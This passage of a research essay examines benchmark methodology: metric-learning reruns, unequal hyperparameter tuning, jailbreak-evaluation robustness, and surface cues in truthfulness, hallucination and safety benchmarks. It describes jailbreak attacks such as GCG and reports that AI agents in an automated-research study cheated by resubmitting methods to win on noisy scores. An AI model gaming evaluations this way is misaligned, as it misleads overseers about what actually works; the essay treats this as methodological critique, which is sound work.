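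Precision@1 needs no clustering, but it depends only on the first neighbour. Musgrave and colleagues therefore recommended MAP@R, which is related to the mean average precision used in search. R is the number of other images in the query's class. MAP@R is the sum of the precisions at the rank of each correct image among the R nearest neighbours, divided by R. If R is 10 and the correct images are at ranks 1 and 10, the precisions are 1 and 2/10, so the score is (1 + 0.2)/10, or 0.12. If they are at ranks 1 and 2, the score is (1 + 1)/10, or 0.20. If all ten are correct, the score is 1. Precision@1 is 100% in all three cases.

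### The rerun

Musgrave and colleagues then compared 13 losses and one combination of a loss with a miner. Every run used the same pretrained BN-Inception backbone, embedding size, cropping method and batch size. For each loss, they searched for the best hyperparameters in 50 steps, as Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues did for recommenders. Each step used four-fold cross-validation. They split the training classes into four groups and validated on each group in turn after training on the other three, so the validation classes, like the test classes, were new to the network. They trained the network ten times with each loss at its best settings and reported the average.

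| Precision@1 (%) | CUB200 | Cars196 | Stanford Online Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network only | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Triplet loss (2006) | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| Contrastive loss (2006) | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Best newer method | 67.7 (multi-similarity with miner, 2019) | 85.5 (CosFace, 2018) | 76.2 (ArcFace, 2019) |

These scores come from joining the embeddings of the four cross-validation models, which raises every score. With single models, the contrastive loss scored 59.7% on CUB200 and the best loss scored 60.2%.

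The contrastive loss led on CUB200, but not by enough for a clear win. It was almost four points behind the best loss on Cars196 and three behind on Stanford Online Products. Those gaps are well outside the confidence intervals, so some of the progress was real. On Cars196, CosFace made about a fifth fewer errors than the contrastive loss, so "marginal at best" seems too harsh there.

Precision@1 may also understate the difference. *Deep Metric Learning with Chance Constraints* (2022) argues that methods with similar Precision@1 can differ more on MAP@R. In the rerun, for example, the best loss on Cars196 beat the contrastive loss by 5% in relative terms on Precision@1 and by 13% on MAP@R, which is still far below 100%.

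Metric learning papers had consistently left out losses designed for face recognition, such as CosFace and ArcFace, even though these were some of the strongest competitors. They had also run the older competitors badly.

The rerun corrected all the flaws at once, so it cannot show how many points each one had contributed. Using the same batch size for every loss also put FastAP, a loss that depends on ranking the images within a batch, at a disadvantage. FastAP did poorly with batches of 32, but with batches of 256 it did about as well as the other losses on CUB200.

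### A second comparison, with a different order

Roth and colleagues reached a similar conclusion at the same time. They compared 14 training objectives on a ResNet-50, averaged five runs, and found that "performance saturates across methods". Most scores on CUB200 were between 60% and 63%. They tuned less extensively, with a small search around the published settings, and Musgrave and colleagues point out that Roth's team did not address feedback from the test set.

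The two studies disagree about which losses are best. The margin loss came last on Stanford Online Products in Musgrave and colleagues' rerun, but Roth and colleagues ranked it among the two best on average. It reached 78.4% on that dataset in their experiments, five points more than the contrastive loss. One likely reason is that Roth and colleagues combined it with the sampling method that Wu and colleagues had designed for it, whereas Musgrave and colleagues tested the loss alone. The backbone may also matter, since Fehérvári and colleagues found that switching from BN-Inception to ResNet-50 raised the margin loss's score on CUB200 from 51.3% to 59.6%.

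Sampling also made a large difference to the triplet loss. On Stanford Online Products, Roth and colleagues got 67.9% with random triplets and 77.4% with the sampling method from Wu's paper. This supports that paper's central claim, that the choice of examples matters at least as much as the loss, although its results tables have held up less well.

Roth and colleagues also found a training change that improved results by more than many of the differences between losses. They randomly swapped the same-class and different-class images in some comparisons. This stops the network from discarding every feature that doesn't help with the training classes, and some of those features may distinguish new classes. The swaps raised the contrastive loss's score on Cars196 from 75.8% to 81.1%, with the same backbone and training setup.

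### Since 2020

Later work supports the idea that the old losses had too few pairs. *Rethinking Deep Contrastive Learning with Embedding Memory* (2021) combined a simple contrastive loss with a memory of embeddings from earlier batches, so each image could be paired with many more others. On all three datasets, this combination beat newer losses that were limited to a single batch, including on MAP@R.

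Some researchers have adopted the stricter tests. *Generalized Sum Pooling for Metric Learning* (2023) uses MAP@R and four-fold training for its main results and puts the older procedure in a supplement. *Potential Field Based Deep Metric Learning* (2024) still uses the conventional settings for its main comparison, but its method also beat earlier losses under the protocol of Musgrave and colleagues. That result is evidence that a new loss can beat older ones in a fair test, although the method's own inventors reported it.

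The old practices also persist. In *Three Things to Know about Deep Metric Learning*, Patel, Tolias and Matas (2024) write that tuning with a fair validation protocol is still "not the standard practice in the literature". *Region-Aware CLS Token Augmentation for Fine-Grained Image Retrieval* (2026) again mixes backbones and embedding sizes in its main table, but it discloses this in the caption and isolates the new technique's effect in separate tests on a single backbone.

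The starting network matters more now than it used to. *FDSML* (2026) reports results for one loss on a ResNet-50 with different kinds of pretraining. Precision@1 on Cars196 was 40.9% with no pretraining and 87.7% with ImageNet pretraining, a difference more than ten times the gap between the contrastive loss and CosFace. Patel and colleagues reached 97.2% on this benchmark by combining a new loss with large pretrained models, which leaves little room for future losses to show an advantage.

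Sometimes a pretrained network does better without any metric learning. *CraterBench-R* (2026) tests whether a system can find other images of the same crater on a planet's surface. Training the pretrained network further with the triplet loss, ArcFace or a newer contrastive loss made its results worse, probably because each crater had only two source images to learn from.

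## How much tuning a baseline is owed

The reruns in recommendation and metric learning tested about 50 settings for each old method. The number matters because searching over settings raises a method's reported score even if the method is no better than its rival.

### How search alone produces a gain

Suppose two methods are equally good, and each one's scores across its possible settings follow a bell curve with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 2. A team runs the old method once and gets about 70. It then tries 50 settings of its own method and reports the best score, which averages about 74.5. If the team had tuned the old method instead, the old method would have looked 4.5 points better. Most of the gain comes early in the search, since the best of 5 tries averages 72.3 and the best of 1,000 averages 76.5.

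The 4.5-point gap will hold on new data if some settings really are better. If all the settings are equally good and the scores differ only by luck, the winner will fall back to 70. Luck can produce a gap that large on a validation set of 500 items, because a method with an independent 70% chance of being right on each item will vary in score by about two points. Usually, both causes contribute. If luck accounts for half of the variance, the winner keeps about half of its lead.

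Luck can also enter through training. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) found that the best settings can depend strongly on the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. A search may therefore find settings that work well only with the seeds it used.

A clean test set removes the part of a gain that comes from luck, which test-set feedback had let into metric learning scores. It does not correct for tuning one method more than the other. When settings differ in quality, the 4.5-point gain will persist on any amount of new data, but it doesn't show which method is better, because nobody searched for the old method's best settings.

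### The winner can depend on the budget

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that researchers report how a method's expected best score grows with the search budget. The calculation uses validation scores that a team already has from a random search:

expected best of n tries = Σ v × [P(score ≤ v)ⁿ − P(score < v)ⁿ]

The sum runs over the observed scores v, and P(score ≤ v) is the share of trials that scored v or less. All n tries score at most v with probability P(score ≤ v)ⁿ, so the bracket is the probability that the best one scores exactly v.

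Suppose five trials of a simple method scored 68, 69, 70, 71 and 72, and five trials of a complex one scored 55, 60, 65, 72 and 78. With three tries, the chance that the complex method's best score is 78 is 1 − (4/5)³, or 0.488. Doing the same for every score gives two curves that cross:

| Tries | Simple method | Complex method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 70.8 | 70.6 |
| 3 | 71.2 | 73.1 |

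A team that could afford one try would choose the simple method, and a team that could afford three would choose the complex one.

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) shows that the formula underestimates the best score on average, because it can count the same trial more than once among the n tries. The paper's correction averages the best score over every set of n different trials. In the example, at two tries, the correction gives 71.0 for the simple method and 71.8 for the complex one, which reverses their order. In one of the paper's simulations, the original formula also gave the wrong ranking of two document classifiers.

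Curves from real experiments cross too. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and a convolutional neural network on sorting film reviews into five grades. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy up to about 10 trials, and the network was ahead after that. In another test, they compared ways of using ELMo, a pretrained language model, in a classifier. An earlier paper had recommended keeping ELMo's parameters fixed, which worked best for search budgets of about six hours to a day. With ten days, training the parameters further was better, and with less than two hours, leaving ELMo out was better.

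### What papers disclose

In *Everyone's a Winner! On Hyperparameter Tuning of Recommendation Models*, Shehzad and Jannach (2023) showed that unequal tuning can determine which model appears best. They ran seven neural recommenders on three datasets, first with settings picked arbitrarily from plausible ranges and then with settings from a search of 10 to 50 steps. On every dataset, the lowest-scoring tuned network beat the highest-scoring untuned one, so any of the seven could have been reported as the best if it alone had been tuned. They measured performance by nDCG, which is higher when the items a user chose appear nearer the top of the list. On a dataset of film ratings, the lowest tuned score was 0.100 and the highest untuned score was 0.071. Tuning raised one network, Mult-VAE, from 0.006 to 0.294.

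The experiment shows what unequal tuning can do, but it probably overstates the usual effect, because arbitrary settings are probably worse than the defaults most researchers would use. The linear model EASE would have come first on all three datasets. It has only one important hyperparameter, and even with a random value for it, EASE would have ranked around the middle of the tuned networks. Tuning a simple baseline fairly can take much less work than tuning a complex one.

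Readers often cannot tell how much a baseline was tuned. Shehzad and Jannach examined 21 recommender papers from 2022 and found two that gave the search ranges and final settings for all methods and datasets. Mukhtar, Jannach and Wotawa reviewed 56 papers on using neural networks to find faulty code in *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024). Of these papers, 73% discussed tuning the researchers' own model, but 78% had no information on tuning the baselines, and none reported the baselines' best settings.

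Poor documentation doesn't prove that researchers skipped tuning. But tuning several baselines can take days or weeks, and Mukhtar and colleagues find it surprising that people would do that much work and not mention it. Dodge and colleagues found that 10% of 50 language-processing papers from 2018 reported the number of tuning trials. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether a different tuning budget would have changed which method won.

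### Rules for a fair search

The simplest rule is to give every method the same number of trials, as the 50-trial searches did. But 50 trials that cover one hyperparameter thoroughly would cover nine very thinly. Dodge and colleagues add that researchers already know good ranges for popular methods, and nobody can measure how much past work went into finding them. The search procedure can also favour one method over another. In *Towards Fair and Rigorous Evaluations*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2024) tuned six recommenders with seven procedures and concluded that the most suitable procedure depends on the recommender and the dataset.

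Giving each method equal compute accounts for the computing time each trial takes. In the film review test, one run took 39 seconds for the neural network on a graphics processor and 1.56 seconds for logistic regression on an ordinary processor, so ten runs of the network took as long as 250 of logistic regression. This is the right comparison for someone with a fixed budget, but it penalises a method for slow code and can miss a method that would do better after a longer search.

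Another rule is to keep tuning each method until nothing more helps. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, did this for optimizers, the procedures that adjust a language model's parameters during training. Inventors of new optimizers had claimed that theirs were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard one. Wen and colleagues tuned 11 optimizers by changing one setting at a time, keeping any improvement, and repeating until no change helped. No new optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and the speedup shrank to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. This tuning takes so much compute that the rule is practical only for small experiments. They did the full search only on models of up to about half a billion parameters and extrapolated the settings for the largest ones.

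A gain can remain after the baseline is tuned. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports that a newer optimizer, MuonH, kept a 20% to 30% speedup over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, in a setup taken from Wen and colleagues. Its lead grew with longer training.

Published default settings require no tuning and anyone can check them, but they may have been chosen for a different model or dataset. Several optimizer papers took their AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made training up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, a speedup as large as most of the gains claimed over AdamW. Giving both methods the same settings is no fairer, because the best settings can differ between methods. The best weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, was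 about 0.6 for an optimizer called Lion and 0.1 for AdamW.

Rendle and colleagues favour reusing results that a whole community has tuned, as Netflix Prize contestants did for matrix factorization. They doubt that one team's hyperparameter search is enough, because a newcomer may not know which ranges to search or may overlook steps that experts take for granted, such as shuffling the training data. However, most benchmarks have no such community. Reused scores can also be poor, as they were for the contrastive loss in metric learning.

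No rule suits every comparison, but Dodge and colleagues point out that if a method with a small search budget beats one with a large budget, searching the winner's settings further cannot reverse the result. But if the method with the large budget wins, the extra search may be the reason. Researchers who claim that a new method is better should therefore search at least as hard for the baseline's best settings as for their own method's. Critics who claim that an old method is better owe the new one the same effort, so it matters that Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues kept the published settings for most of the neural recommenders.

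### Prompts, thresholds and judges

In AI safety, the simple baseline is often a general-purpose model with a prompt, and the wording of that prompt is a setting to tune. A team that spends weeks on a detector but writes only one prompt for the baseline leaves the baseline untuned. For a fair comparison, the team would try several wordings, and perhaps several models, on validation data before using the test set. It should also choose the baseline's cut-off the same way it chooses the detector's, because a default such as 50 on a suspicion scale from 0 to 100 is arbitrary.

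A judge model that scores the experiment needs different treatment. Researchers can tune it to agree with human labels, but they should stop changing it before they compare methods. Otherwise they could choose the judge that favours their own method.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) describes how these problems affect research on jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Common datasets have only 100 to 500 requests, and some papers use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 42% to 58%, so many reported differences could be due to chance.

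Setup details can matter as much. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, an attack that searches for text to add to a request, on the model Llama 3.1 8B. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable setups that differed in details such as conversation formatting and the model's numerical precision. Without a system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, the rate was 47%.

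Attack budgets often differ as well. Researchers usually run GCG with default settings that use a very large number of steps. This makes it look inefficient, although it can succeed often with far fewer. Beyer and colleagues recommend fixing either the budget or the success rate when comparing attacks.

Attacks that make many attempts also benefit from a judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, independently each time. An attack that makes up to 60 attempts per request, stopping at the first apparent success, would seem to succeed on 45% of requests even if every reply were harmless. Real judges also disagree in ways that favour particular methods. Across about 5.3 million replies, the success rates from two popular judges differed by up to 25% for some attacks. Beyer and colleagues suggest using several judges and checking around 100 replies by hand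 for each new attack or defence.

The case against stricter standards is that small datasets make experiments affordable for university groups, and 50 requests are enough to reveal a large effect. Image generation also advanced quickly despite metrics that researchers criticised. These are good reasons to accept rough evidence for large effects, but not for a difference of a few points between two defences.

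### Automated researchers against human ones

Budgets are harder to judge when the comparison is between researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a 2026 study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could invent training methods that reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the truth). For each of ten failures, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed methods, trained a small model with them and received scores on three to five safety benchmarks. As a human baseline, 28 researchers with AI safety experience contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven.

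The researchers and the agents worked under very different limits. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea to write a proposal, which others then implemented. They saw no results and could not revise anything. The agents had up to 48 hours, shared their results, and produced about 150 scored methods per failure, compared with an average of about four human ideas. If all the ideas had been equally good and their scores had followed a bell curve, the best of 150 would still have been about 1.6 standard deviations above the best of four.

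The scoring rule made feedback especially valuable. The total score was a geometric mean, which is zero if one of the benchmarks shows no improvement. An agent that scored zero could see which benchmark was responsible and try again, but a researcher who scored zero could not try again.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge both the lack of revision and the upward bias from taking the best of 150 noisy scores, and they do not treat the result as a direct comparison. In dollars, however, the researchers had the larger budget. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, and they paid the researchers $150 an hour. Five agents running for 48 hours would therefore cost $960, not counting the computing for training, while a single human idea that took the full eight hours would cost $1,200. The result is decent evidence that agents are a cheap way to find good methods, but weak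 evidence that their ideas are better than a researcher's.

The study also tested each failure on a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw. The method that scored highest on the visible benchmarks beat the untrained model on the held-out one for all ten failures. Luck in choosing the best of 150 cannot easily explain this, because the held-out scores weren't used to choose the method. This comparison with an untrained model shows that the agents' methods work, but it doesn't show how researchers would have done with 150 tries.

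A held-out benchmark can also show that a gain is real but narrow. Chen and colleagues had agents optimise for a single benchmark of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes. The winning method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed the gap by 2% in one case and widened it by 12% in the other. More test items from the first benchmark would not have revealed that the gain failed to carry over.

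Some agents tried to exploit noise by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a better score. This accounted for 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that Chen and colleagues confirmed among 1,601 methods. One agent described it as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One rerun reached the top three for its failure, but none became a reported result.

In a better-matched comparison from the same study, 30 new agent runs started from a human idea and 30 others chose their own direction. Both groups could test and revise their methods, and they performed about equally well. This shows only that these agents did not need a researcher to choose their starting point. Human ideas may still have helped both groups, because all the runs had access to a review of earlier research.

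## Truthfulness and hallucination tests that surface cues can answer

Even if every method is tuned equally, a comparison is uninformative when a classifier can predict the labels from the wording of the test items. The usual check is a blind baseline, and the best-known early example comes from natural language inference. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues gave a classifier the hypotheses in SNLI without the premises, and it got about 67% of the labels right. Crowd workers had written one hypothesis for each label, and someone who has to contradict a sentence may simply add "nobody" or "not". *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) recounts the SNLI result and a follow-up that extended it to ten datasets.

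Tests of truthfulness and hallucination (fluent text that is false or unsupported) can have the same weakness, because their true and false answers often also differ in style.

### TruthfulQA and its binary version

*TruthfulQA* (2021) is a benchmark of 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a common misconception. One asks what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The true answer is that they pass through your digestive system, and a false one is that watermelons grow in your stomach. The best model at the time was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models did worse than smaller ones. According to *TruthfulQA*, this may be because larger models are better at imitating the falsehoods in their training text, or because the questions exploit some other weakness of theirs.

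In the original task, a model wrote its own answer and people judged it. To help the judges, the designers supplied several correct and incorrect reference answers to each question, many of them paraphrases of one another. They also made a multiple-choice version with one correct answer and four or five incorrect ones. For this version, testers originally compared the probabilities a model gave to each answer separately, but it became common to show a model all the options at once and ask it to pick one.

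Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, explain how the answer options can inflate scores. If three options say in different words that swallowed seeds will grow into a plant inside you, and a fourth says that they pass through, a test-taker who knows nothing about digestion can pick the fourth because it is the odd one out. Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% this way with the question hidden, compared with about 20% for guessing. They advised people to stop using multiple-choice TruthfulQA and HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark.

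Evans and Lin, who helped create TruthfulQA, worked with Chua to replace its multiple-choice version with a binary one. Each question now has two options, one correct answer and the best incorrect answer, so neither can be the odd one out. The official file has 790 such pairs because 27 questions had no designated best incorrect answer. Nearly all models score higher on the binary version, as expected when guessing earns 50%.

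### Six features of the answer text

Namjoo and colleagues then tested whether the binary version had other cues. They reduced each of its 1,580 answers to six numbers:

- the number of negation words, such as "no" and "not"
- whether the answer opens with a negation
- the rate of hedging words, such as "probably"
- the number of words
- the average length of the words
- the variety of the words, meaning the share that are distinct

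They trained a logistic regression on these numbers to label single answers as true or false, and tested it on answers to questions outside its training data. Its input included neither the question nor the competing answer, yet it labeled 68.9% of the answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.715.

Most of the signal came from negation. A quarter of the true answers start with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, and the word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. Without the two negation features, the AUROC falls to 0.592.

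Namjoo and colleagues point out that the classifier's score of 68.9% is higher than the best model's 66.9% on one public TruthfulQA leaderboard. That comparison is weak, as they partly acknowledge, because the models on the leaderboard answer questions, while the classifier labels answers one at a time. They also note that current models approach the human score on the binary version. The better comparison is with guessing, which would be right half the time.

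On 13 other benchmarks, the same six features gave AUROCs ranging from 0.500, no better than chance, on RTE (a small language inference dataset) to 0.973 on the question-answering part of HaluEval.

A stronger blind baseline does better on TruthfulQA, but its score is harder to interpret. Namjoo and colleagues cite work by Chandak and colleagues, who fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to choose between the two answers without seeing the question. It chose correctly 83% of the time. But unlike an SNLI hypothesis, whose label depends on the premise, the claim that watermelons grow in your stomach is false whatever the question was, and a model that knows about digestion can reject it. Some of the 83% may therefore come from the knowledge that TruthfulQA is supposed to measure. The lower figure of 68.9% is clearer evidence of a fault, because it came from six counts of words and letters,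 which contain no such knowledge.

### Removing the pairs that carry the cue

To repair the benchmark, Namjoo and colleagues designed a procedure called Audit-Prune, which removes question pairs until the six features can barely separate true answers from false ones. It starts by fitting the classifier to all 790 pairs, which gives each feature a weight. It then scores each pair by how strongly it reinforces the cues:

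pair's score = Σ |weight of the feature| × |gap between the two answers|

The gap is the difference between the true and false answers on that feature, in standard deviations. The sum includes only features where the pair's gap is in the same direction as the gap across the whole dataset.

Suppose the classifier used only two features, negation count with a weight of 0.7 and length with a weight of 0.2, and true answers were on average higher on both. In one pair, the true answer has more negations by two standard deviations but is shorter. The pair scores 0.7 × 2, or 1.4, and length adds nothing. In another pair, the false answer has more negations and the true one is longer by one standard deviation, so the pair scores 0.2 × 1, or 0.2. The procedure would remove the first pair long before the second, which helps cancel the negation cue.

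After each removal, the procedure refits the classifier and scores the remaining pairs again. It stops when the classifier's cross-validated AUROC is at or below a chosen limit, here 0.53. Then it goes back through the removed pairs and restores any that would not push the AUROC over the limit, until no more can be restored. The refitting is essential, because when Namjoo and colleagues scored the pairs only once and removed them in order of those scores, the AUROC never fell below 0.583.

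The result is TruthfulQA-476, which keeps 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 that the last step restored. The six features now have an accuracy of 52.2% and an AUROC of 0.528. These low figures don't independently show that the repair worked, because the procedure selected the pairs to make them low. The pairs could also still contain cues that the six features miss. On SNLI, for example, the six features have an AUROC of only 0.591, but a classifier that uses the words of the hypothesis does much better than guessing.

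TruthfulQA-476, the cleaned subset, ranks models in much the same order as the full benchmark. Across 14 open models, its rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.915, compared with an average of 0.961 for random subsets of the same size. About 8% of the random subsets had a lower correlation than TruthfulQA-476. The models ranged from a small 2019-era GPT-2 derivative to a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, so ranking them roughly correctly was not very hard.

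The losses are uneven across topics, although Namjoo and colleagues describe the pruning as broad and all 37 categories keep at least one pair. Superstitions fell from 22 pairs to 6, nutrition from 16 to 3, and politics from 10 to 1, while general misconceptions kept 78 of 100. Superstitions probably lost so many pairs because the true answer to these questions is so often that nothing happens.

The best defence of the original benchmark is that negation is often the right answer to a misconception. Namjoo and colleagues accept this, and a test of common misconceptions should reward some doubt. However, a test on which doubt alone earns a good score cannot distinguish factual knowledge from a habit of choosing negative answers. Pruning makes this distinction easier but removes many legitimate questions. Adding questions whose surprising answer is "yes" instead would keep those questions,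 but someone would have to verify every new answer.

### Answer length and hallucination labels

Hallucination detectors score each of a model's answers for how likely it is to be false. To evaluate a detector, researchers need labels, and many have taken them from ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, show how this practice makes an answer's length a cue to its label. They asked two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, questions from three standard datasets and followed the usual rule of labeling an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE score is below 0.3.

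In one of their examples, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference answer is "1813", and the model replies with a 12-word sentence that gives the author and 1813. One of the 12 words matches, so precision is 1/12, recall is 1, and the F1 score is 2/13, or 0.15. The rule therefore labels a correct answer a hallucination. With a one-word reference answer, it does this to every correct answer of six words or more.

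Mistral tended to write full sentences. When it had no worked examples to imitate, ROUGE marked 7.8% of its answers on one dataset as correct, while GPT-4o mini, acting as a judge, marked 39.0% as correct. Janiak and colleagues then compared detectors under both kinds of label. Perplexity measures how improbable the model found its own words. Eigenscore measures how much the model's activations vary across repeated answers to the same question, and semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies. These are Mistral's average AUROCs over the three datasets:

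| Detector | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words or tokens in the answer | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| Eigenscore | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 |

Answer length beats every published detector on average under ROUGE labels, but it loses most of its advantage under the judge's labels, where semantic entropy is clearly ahead. Eigenscore's correlation with answer length was 0.89 for Mistral, which suggests that its high score under ROUGE came largely from length.

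The most dramatic figure in *The Illusion of Progress* is a 45.9% drop in perplexity's AUROC on one dataset, from 0.852 to 0.584. Dividing the difference by the lower number gives 45.9%. Dividing by the starting value, as most readers would expect, gives 31%, which is still a large drop.

Janiak and colleagues also say that length often matches or exceeds sophisticated detectors under the judge's labels, which is true of some detectors but not the best ones. When the models saw five worked examples first, the best length statistic for Llama had an average AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.773 for semantic entropy. For Mistral, the figures were 0.713 and 0.732. The best length statistic also differed between the models. For Llama it was the variation in length across repeated answers, which scored only 0.610 on Mistral, so anyone who had to choose one statistic in advance would have done worse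 on one of the models.

When ROUGE supplies the labels, a high score for length as a detector shows a fault in the test, because the labels depend on length. With the judge's labels, longer answers really were wrong more often, perhaps because one error led to others, so length is a simple detector that a new method ought to beat. The judge is imperfect too, but it agreed with people much more often than ROUGE did on 200 answers. Janiak and colleagues picked answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so this result shows which to trust when they disagree, not how often each is right overall.

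### PARALLAX and the source of HaluBench

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) ran a larger comparison of 22 detection methods, using 12 models and six datasets. They tested all 22 methods on Llama 3.3 70B but only a few on the other 11 models. Many of the methods read a model's activations, and the question was whether the activations show that the model is unsure or only reflect differences in the text.

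In four of the datasets, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA, the model reads prewritten answers instead of producing its own. As a control for these datasets, Hussain and Kantarcioglu used a text-similarity score, which compares the words of the hallucinated answer with those of the reference answer and gives rare words more weight. It had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval without any access to the model. DRIFT, a probe that reads how activations change from layer to layer, scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the same questions.

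The control needs the reference answer, which a detector would not have in practice. Its published formula gives one number for each pair of answers, so it is unclear how the score ranked the two answers within a pair. But the conclusion about HaluEval does not depend on the control. Hallucinated answers in that benchmark average 11.2 words and accurate ones 2.3, and the six features of Namjoo and colleagues, which use no reference answer, reached 0.973.

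Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat the other two datasets, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as free of this fault because the model supposedly wrote the answers itself. On RAGTruth, DRIFT scored 0.47 and SAPLMA, a 2023 probe that reads a single layer, scored 0.46, so neither did better than guessing. On HaluBench, both scored 0.91, and each averaged about 0.88 across the 12 models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that these probes detect a real signal that most other methods miss.

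Namjoo and colleagues traced 10,000 of HaluBench's 14,900 test items to HaluEval. These items are exact copies with the original labels, and the six features reach an AUROC of 0.971 on them without the question or the supporting text. At least two-thirds of HaluBench therefore has the flaw that Hussain and Kantarcioglu wanted to avoid. Their own results were also a warning, because text similarity scored 0.77 on HaluBench in their results table, even though they describe it as no better than chance on the two supposedly clean datasets.

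A rough calculation shows how much of the 0.91 the copied items could explain. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 HaluBench items and do not say how many came from HaluEval. Suppose they drew them at random, so that about 67% did, and that half the items from each source were hallucinated. AUROC compares pairs of one hallucinated and one accurate item. In 45% of these pairs both items would come from HaluEval, in 11% neither would, and in 44% one would. Now take a detector that knows only the six surface features and gives every item from outside HaluEval the same middling score. It would order 97.1% of the first group correctly and half of the second. In the mixed group, it would be right about 94.4% of the time, which is the accuracy of the six features on HaluEval:

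0.45 × 0.971 + 0.11 × 0.5 + 0.44 × 0.944 ≈ 0.91

If the detector scored the other items randomly instead of giving them all the same score, the total would be about 0.82. So a detector with no information about the model's knowledge could match the two probes or come fairly close.

This does not prove that the probes relied on length. A version of DRIFT trained on HaluEval transferred better to HaluBench than to any other dataset (AUROC 0.725), as expected if the two share items. But training on HaluBench and testing on HaluEval gave only 0.560, which a single shared cue would not easily explain. The 0.91 is best treated as unexplained until someone reports separate results for the copied items and the rest, and tests the six features on the same 500 items.

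Without HaluBench, the case for the probes is weaker. On TruthfulQA with Llama 3.3 70B, SAPLMA scored 0.751 and DRIFT 0.729, while the six features scored 0.715 on a slightly different version of the test. Hussain and Kantarcioglu flag a method as suspect when it scores within 0.05 of their text control, which scored 0.69, so DRIFT fails their own rule. SAPLMA passes, but would fail if the six features were the control. With Qwen2.5 72B, SAPLMA scored 0.874, well above either text baseline, so these cues probably do not explain all of the probes' performance.

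Some details in *PARALLAX* also conflict. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their table lists one at 0.78. DRIFT's score on MedHallu, a medical dataset, is 0.55 in the main table and 0.89 in an appendix. Independent evidence supports the broad finding about HaluEval, but small differences between methods in this study are not very reliable.

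### Whether models use the cues

The presence of a cue in the data does not prove that a model used it, as the experiments with rewritten premises in language inference showed. In another example, from PARALLAX, SAPLMA scored only 0.54 on HaluEval, where a few word counts were enough to score 0.973.

Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, audited six benchmarks that test whether a model can recognise danger from an image and a request. For instance, a question about camera settings for photographing trains is harmless from a viewpoint above a rail yard but dangerous from the track. On the chat part of one benchmark, MSSBench, they tested a rule that ignores what the image shows and labels a case unsafe whenever the image's longest side exceeds 640 pixels. The rule was right on 82.3% of 1,200 cases. It beat four of seven commercial models and statistically tied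 with two. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, at 88.4%.

The rule works because the safe images came from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, and the unsafe ones came from the web. This is a source confound, a fault that also affects data for lie-detection probes. Barrios and Barrios made a corrected set of 88 pairs with matching image sizes. On that set, the size rule was right half the time, no better than guessing, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0%.

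The same fault did not appear in the other five benchmarks, where rules based on image size were right at most 58.2% of the time. Two of the five had different problems. In HoliSafe, the safe and unsafe cases in each pair share an image, so only the request distinguishes them. One model reached an AUROC of 0.914 without the image. The request is a legitimate part of the task, but a high score is not evidence that a model understands the image. In MOSSBench, all 300 items in one part are safe and all 244 in the other are unsafe, so anything that identifies the part also predicts the label. VSCBench had no such cue.

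To test whether models used image size on MSSBench, Barrios and Barrios padded every image to the same dimensions. The two open models that had best ranked unsafe scenes above safe ones lost only 0.013 and 0.006 AUROC. The commercial models also showed no clear loss of accuracy on the 212 cases where the size rule gives the wrong answer. These models were probably responding to the scenes, but readers could not have known this from the benchmark score alone.

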